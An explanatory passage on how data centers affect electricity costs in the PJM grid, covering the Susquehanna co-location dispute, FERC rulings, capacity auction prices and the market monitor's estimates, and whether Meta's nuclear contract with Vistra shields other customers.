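A contract can affect other customers more directly if the data center sits beside the power plant and takes electricity before it reaches the public grid. Amazon planned this arrangement, called co-location, at Susquehanna, a Pennsylvania nuclear plant owned by Talen Energy, and in 2024 it bought a data center campus next to the plant. The plant's grid agreement allowed 300 MW of co-located demand, and PJM asked the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), which regulates wholesale power markets, to raise this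 to 480 MW.

Two utility companies, Exelon and AEP, objected that the data center would benefit from the grid without paying its share. Energy Central's *FERC dumps PJM data center-nuclear plant co-location plan* reports that they said this could cost them up to $140 million a year, a figure Susquehanna's owner disputed. PJM's market monitor, Monitoring Analytics, also opposed the plan, saying the data center would benefit mainly by avoiding regulation and the charges that come with it, including those for transmission and distribution.

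In the example above, co-location raises the energy price by the same amount as an ordinary grid connection. With co-location, the reactor sends 500 MW less to the grid, but the grid also has 500 MW less demand to meet. The dispute is therefore mostly about other costs. A co-located data center may still rely on the grid when the reactor stops, so somebody has to pay for the lines and the backup plants. PJM may also need new lines, because it planned the existing ones assuming the reactor would feed them.

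The monitor worried more that many owners would do the same. In its *2024 Quarterly State of the Market Report for PJM* (2024), Monitoring Analytics complained that PJM hadn't explained how it would meet growing demand "even without removing multiple large base load units from the system".

FERC rejected the Susquehanna change in November 2024, and Amazon and Talen later replaced the arrangement with one much like Meta's, in which the power goes through the grid. Foley & Lardner reports that the new contract covers 1,920 MW, should reach its full volume by 2032 and runs through 2042.

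FERC then set general rules for co-location in PJM. In December 2025 it found PJM's existing terms unjust and unreasonable because they were unclear and inconsistent, according to a FERC summary. It told PJM to offer four kinds of transmission service, which Foley & Lardner's *FERC Opens New Paths for Co-Located Loads in PJM* describes:

- Full network service, with charges based on everything the data center uses, including what it gets from the plant next door.
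- Temporary interruptible service, for a data center that is waiting for the grid upgrades it needs for full service.
- A fixed reservation for the amount it expects to take from the grid.
- An interruptible version of that reservation.

Under a fixed reservation, a 1,000 MW data center that expected to take only 200 MW from the grid could reserve 200 MW. PJM would plan and buy capacity for only that amount. If the reactor stopped, the data center would have to cut its use to 200 MW or pay a penalty.

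The order also limits how quickly an existing plant can leave the grid. JD Supra's *FERC Directs PJM to Facilitate Faster Integration of Large Electric Loads* says an owner must pay for the transmission upgrades needed for reliability and can't withdraw capacity until they are all in service. In June 2026 FERC accepted terms for the three new services but asked PJM for further changes, according to Troutman Energy Report's *FERC Addresses Arguments on Rehearing and Requires Additional PJM Tariff Revisions* (2026).

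Meta and Vistra avoid most of these problems because the reactors stay connected to the grid as before. If Meta had put a 1,000 MW data center beside Perry, as little as 268 MW of the reactor's present output would have reached the grid.

The monitor still wants existing plants to stay in PJM's markets. In May 2026 it asked FERC to impose this as a condition on MARA, a bitcoin-mining company that was buying a power plant to supply data centers, according to Certrec's *PJM Monitor Urges FERC to Condition MARA Power Plant Acquisition*. Perry and Davis-Besse will probably meet this standard under the Meta contract, because their energy will keep going to the grid and PJM generally requires existing plants to offer their capacity in its auctions.

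### The capacity auctions

Capacity prices work much like energy prices, with one price for nearly everyone. When PJM expects more demand, it has to buy more capacity, and if supply is tight, the price of all capacity goes up. The table shows the last four auctions. Each delivery year runs from June to May.

| Delivery year | Price per MW per day | Total charges | Amount due to data centers | Share |
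|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2025/2026 | $269.92 | $14.7 billion | $9.3 billion | 64% |
| 2026/2027 | $329.17 | $16.1 billion | $7.3 billion | 45% |
| 2027/2028 | $333.44 | $16.4 billion | $6.5 billion | 40% |
| 2028/2029 | $325.00 | $16.4 billion | $6.3 billion | 38% |

The prices come from Lahvis and colleagues, who put the price in the auction before these four at $28.92. The amounts attributed to data centers are the monitor's estimates, taken from its complaint to FERC (Monitoring Analytics, 2025), its annual report (Monitoring Analytics, 2026), and remarks by its president, Joseph Bowring, to Utility Dive. These amounts add up to $29.4 billion, or 46 percent of all capacity charges in the four auctions. The first two totals were calculated from the monitor's other figures.

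Monitoring Analytics makes these estimates by calculating each auction's result with and without data centers in PJM's demand forecast. The difference is the extra amount that customers pay plant owners because of data centers, both existing ones and those PJM expects. The Pennsylvania Office of Consumer Advocate (2026) relies on the monitor's work and agrees that large new loads are overwhelmingly responsible for the rise in capacity prices.

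A price cap has limited what PJM can charge since the auction for 2026/2027, so the falling share in the table doesn't mean that data centers matter less. The monitor estimates that the cap saved customers $13.1 billion in its first two auctions, according to Utility Dive. Without the cap, the price in the latest auction, in July 2026, would have been $555, according to Modo Energy's *PJM’s 2028/29 capacity auction*.

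A price cap limits bills but doesn't add supply. PJM (2026) reported that the July auction left it 6,831 MW short of what it needs to keep supply failures to one event in ten years. The previous auction fell about 6,500 MW short, and before these two the region as a whole had never missed the target. PJM still expects a reserve of 14.7 percent in 2028/2029, so the shortfall doesn't make blackouts certain. When the price is already at the cap, another data center can't raise it, but it does make the shortage worse, and other customers bear some of the added risk.

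Meta's contract doesn't change the balance between supply and demand in these auctions. Perry and Davis-Besse can provide the same capacity as before, and Meta's data centers need the same amount with or without the contract.

### How reliable are the monitor's estimates?

Much of the cost comes from data centers that don't exist yet. According to the Ohio Manufacturers' Association's *Watchdog* (2026), which summarizes the monitor's analysis, forecasts of future data centers raised capacity prices in the 2027/2028 auction by 61 percent, while existing and committed ones raised them by 4 percent. Those percentages imply that about $6 billion of the $6.5 billion came from expected demand. PJM has to rely on forecasts because it buys capacity years ahead. But if companies never build some of these data centers, customers will have paid for capacity nobody needed.

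The method also holds supply fixed. Without data centers, low prices would probably have led some owners to close old plants, and prices would then have risen somewhat. The estimates therefore measure how data centers affected particular auctions better than they predict what PJM would look like after ten years without them.

Boswall, Knuhtsen and Eliahou Ontiveros (2026) put more of the blame on PJM in *$12B of US ratepayers' money wasted on a modeling mistake*. They reconstructed the model PJM uses to decide how much capacity it needs, and estimated that errors in it cost customers $12 billion between 2025 and 2027. They work for SemiAnalysis, a research firm that sells energy forecasts to companies following the data center industry.

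Their finding is compatible with the monitor's. Bad modeling can lead PJM to buy too much capacity while data centers make each extra megawatt more expensive. The two estimates may count some of the same dollars, so adding them would be a mistake. Neither estimate depends on who has a contract with Perry.

### Meta's demand arrives before the uprates

Vistra's uprates should help other customers because they add supply to the same grid, but customers will have to wait for them. Adam Holmes, an Ohio state representative, made a similar point in Vistra's announcement, saying that companies committed to increasing nuclear generation would "benefit all ratepayers" in the state.

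Epoch AI's projections imply that when Prometheus reaches full size in the third quarter of 2028, roughly 550 MW of its computing load will be on the grid, not counting cooling. The rest will be in the tents, which have their own gas plants. Vistra's first uprate, at Perry, isn't due until 2031, so Prometheus could run at full size for about three years without any new power from Vistra. Even the full 433 MW of new power would cover only about four-fifths of that grid load.

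Vistra's 433 MW of uprates is still large by PJM's recent standards. In the July 2026 auction, new plants and uprates across PJM supplied only 525 MW of accredited capacity. But PJM's forecast of peak demand had risen by about 2,000 MW since the previous auction, and Vistra's uprates would fill only about 6 percent of PJM's capacity shortfall. If PJM is still that short in the 2030s, the uprates would make blackouts less likely but do little to lower the capacity price.

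Meta is adding new power supply more quickly for its tent data centers. The computers that run on gas power don't need PJM's capacity unless Meta later connects them to the grid.

### Fewer plants for other buyers

Meta has bought the entire output of Perry and Davis-Besse for 20 years. Unless it resells some, nobody else can get a long-term contract for that power. A city-owned utility or a steel mill that wanted one can still buy electricity from the grid, but it has lost the chance to fix its price for two decades and perhaps to claim the power as clean.

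The effect on other buyers depends on what other power is for sale. The two plants produce only about 7 percent of PJM's nuclear power, and Vistra was apparently still looking for a buyer for Beaver Valley's existing output in November 2026. But technology companies are competing for the remaining reactors and can pay more than most other customers. Many factories wouldn't have wanted the contract anyway at Meta's estimated price of $75 to $100 per MWh.

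Meta's purchase could also make shorter fixed-price deals scarcer. Vistra would otherwise have sold much of this output in advance to traders and electricity suppliers, who use such deals to offer their customers stable prices. The effect on other buyers is small if Meta would have bought the same protection against price changes from another company, but they are left with less protection if Meta has bought more power than it uses in PJM.

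PJM has been encouraging large customers to look for contracts with new plants instead. In June 2026 it began matching them with companies that can offer new generation, storage or reductions in demand, often for ten years or more. Customers can also make their own arrangements, so the matching doesn't prevent another deal like Meta's.

### Should data centers have to bring new power?

PJM, the monitor, state officials and consumer advocates are mostly arguing about new demand that comes without new supply. They disagree about whether a data center should have to bring its own power plant, pay for backup or accept being cut off first.

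The monitor has taken the strictest position. In a November 2025 complaint, it asked FERC to establish that PJM can turn away large loads. RTO Insider reports that FERC denied the complaint because it was already dealing with the issues in other cases. Pennsylvania's governor, Josh Shapiro, agreed that PJM lacked a way to manage the growth in demand, but he opposed "rationing" grid connections and wanted PJM to bring new capacity online faster.

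The monitor now proposes that data centers contract for their own generation. For those that can't, PJM would hold separate auctions and buy capacity for them under 15-year contracts. Bowring argues that this would give data centers reliable power without raising the price for everyone else.

If Meta could use the existing Perry plant's 1,268 MW to meet such a requirement, it could comply without adding anything to the grid. PJM would then have to find other capacity for the customers who had been relying on Perry. Under a rule that counted only new supply, Meta could count the uprates, but only once they were running.

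PJM's plan would have let new data centers connect without bringing new supply if they agreed to be cut off first when power was short (Marcellus Drilling News, *Strike Two*, 2026). FERC rejected most of the plan in October 2026, saying it intruded on the states' authority and appeared discriminatory (Howland, *FERC rejects most of PJM’s large load interconnection plan*, 2026).

PJM also planned a one-time "backstop" purchase of about 6,800 MW to fill its shortfall. Maryland's consumer advocate warned that this could cost customers as much as $562 million (Azhar, 2026, *Maryland Consumer Advocate Challenges PJM Plan to Buy Power*). In September, FERC approved only part of the plan because of concerns about who would pay, and PJM postponed the purchase (Howland, 2026, *FERC chair slams PJM 'mess'*).

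By November, utilities had lowered their forecasts for large loads so much that PJM might need to buy only 630 MW, according to Jefferies analysts cited in *PJM's revised data center backstop procurement plan reduces utility risks* (Howland, 2026). A drop of that size supports the complaint that customers have been paying for data centers that may never open.

The current dispute is over the next capacity auction, which PJM plans to open on 9 December 2026. Consumer advocates and the monitor urged PJM to delay it until it had removed data centers from the forecast (Howland, 2026, *PJM urged to delay base capacity auction*). When PJM's board refused, the advocates for Ohio, Pennsylvania, Maryland, Delaware and Illinois took the request to FERC. The monitor estimates that keeping data centers in the forecast will add another $5 billion to $10 billion in costs (Liu, 2026, *PJM capacity auction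 opens December 9*).

PJM told FERC that every forecast is uncertain and that two weeks was too little time to settle such a large change. Its board chair, Paula Conboy, added that leaving out data centers could lead PJM to buy too little capacity and make the grid less reliable, according to Focal News' *Maryland, Four Other States Urge FERC to Delay PJM Capacity Auction* (2026). The advocates replied that PJM would still have two and a half years to hold the auction.

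Some of the data centers will open, so Conboy's concern would be serious if PJM ignored them. The advocates want PJM to buy capacity for them in a separate auction, which largely addresses the concern, provided PJM can hold that auction in time. PJM's backstop purchase is on hold until spring, which isn't encouraging. FERC had not ruled on the delay as of 4 December, Liu reports, and it gave the parties until 17 December to respond, two days after bidding is due to close.

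### Does Meta pay the full cost?

Meta addressed these complaints when it announced its nuclear agreements. In a passage quoted by Power Magazine, it said it pays "the full costs for energy" used by its data centers so that "consumers don't bear these expenses".

Meta's demand could raise other people's electricity bills even though Meta may well pay all of its own. Suppose a new 1,000 MW data center pays the latest capacity price of $325 per MW per day, or about $119 million a year. If its arrival had raised that price by $5, the 138,318 MW that PJM bought in the July auction would cost about $252 million more, and nearly all of the increase would fall on other customers. With the price at the cap, the added demand would make the grid less reliable for them instead of raising their bills.

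The extra money goes to power plant owners, including Vistra, and may eventually lead some of them to build new plants. In that sense it isn't a cost of producing Meta's electricity, and Meta's statement could be true in a narrow accounting sense. But households with higher bills are still paying for an increase that data centers caused.

The contract also protects Meta from price increases that its own demand helps cause. PJM says customers covered by their own supply or a private contract aren't exposed to the auction price. Meta could even benefit from higher energy prices if its contract price is fixed and it uses less power in PJM than it has bought. For example, if Prometheus were its only load there and ran at 1,022 MW all year, a $10 increase per MWh would add about $90 million to the cost of running it and $175 million to the value of the existing output Meta is buying. Meta's other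 data centers in PJM would reduce that gain.

In July 2025 Ohio's utility regulator approved a special tariff for AEP Ohio, which delivers electricity in New Albany. For up to 12 years, new data centers larger than 25 MW have to pay for at least 85 percent of the capacity they reserve, even if they use less. A data center that reserved 1,000 MW but used only 500 MW would be billed for 850 MW. Data centers also have to show that they can afford these payments, and pay a fee if they leave early.

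The tariff protects AEP Ohio's other customers if the utility builds expensive lines for a data center that never opens or turns out much smaller than planned. It doesn't compensate them for higher energy or capacity prices, which PJM's markets set across the region. It may not cover all of Meta's campus, since it applies to new data centers and Meta has been building there since 2017.

A state tariff also doesn't settle who pays for upgrades to the wider transmission network. In July 2026, advocates from five states complained that a FERC order on large loads in PJM had failed to deal with those costs (Howland, 2026, *FERC fails to shield PJM consumers from data center transmission costs*).

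In March 2026 Meta went further than its January statement and pledged at the White House, along with Google, Microsoft and other companies, to protect consumers from price increases caused by data centers' energy and infrastructure needs. Bowring says the companies can't keep that promise under PJM's current rules, because data centers and households buy capacity in the same auction. Meta could reduce its effect on prices by paying for new supply that starts when its data centers do, as it has with the gas plants in New Albany. The power it is buying from Vistra won't reduce that effect until Perry's uprate is finished.
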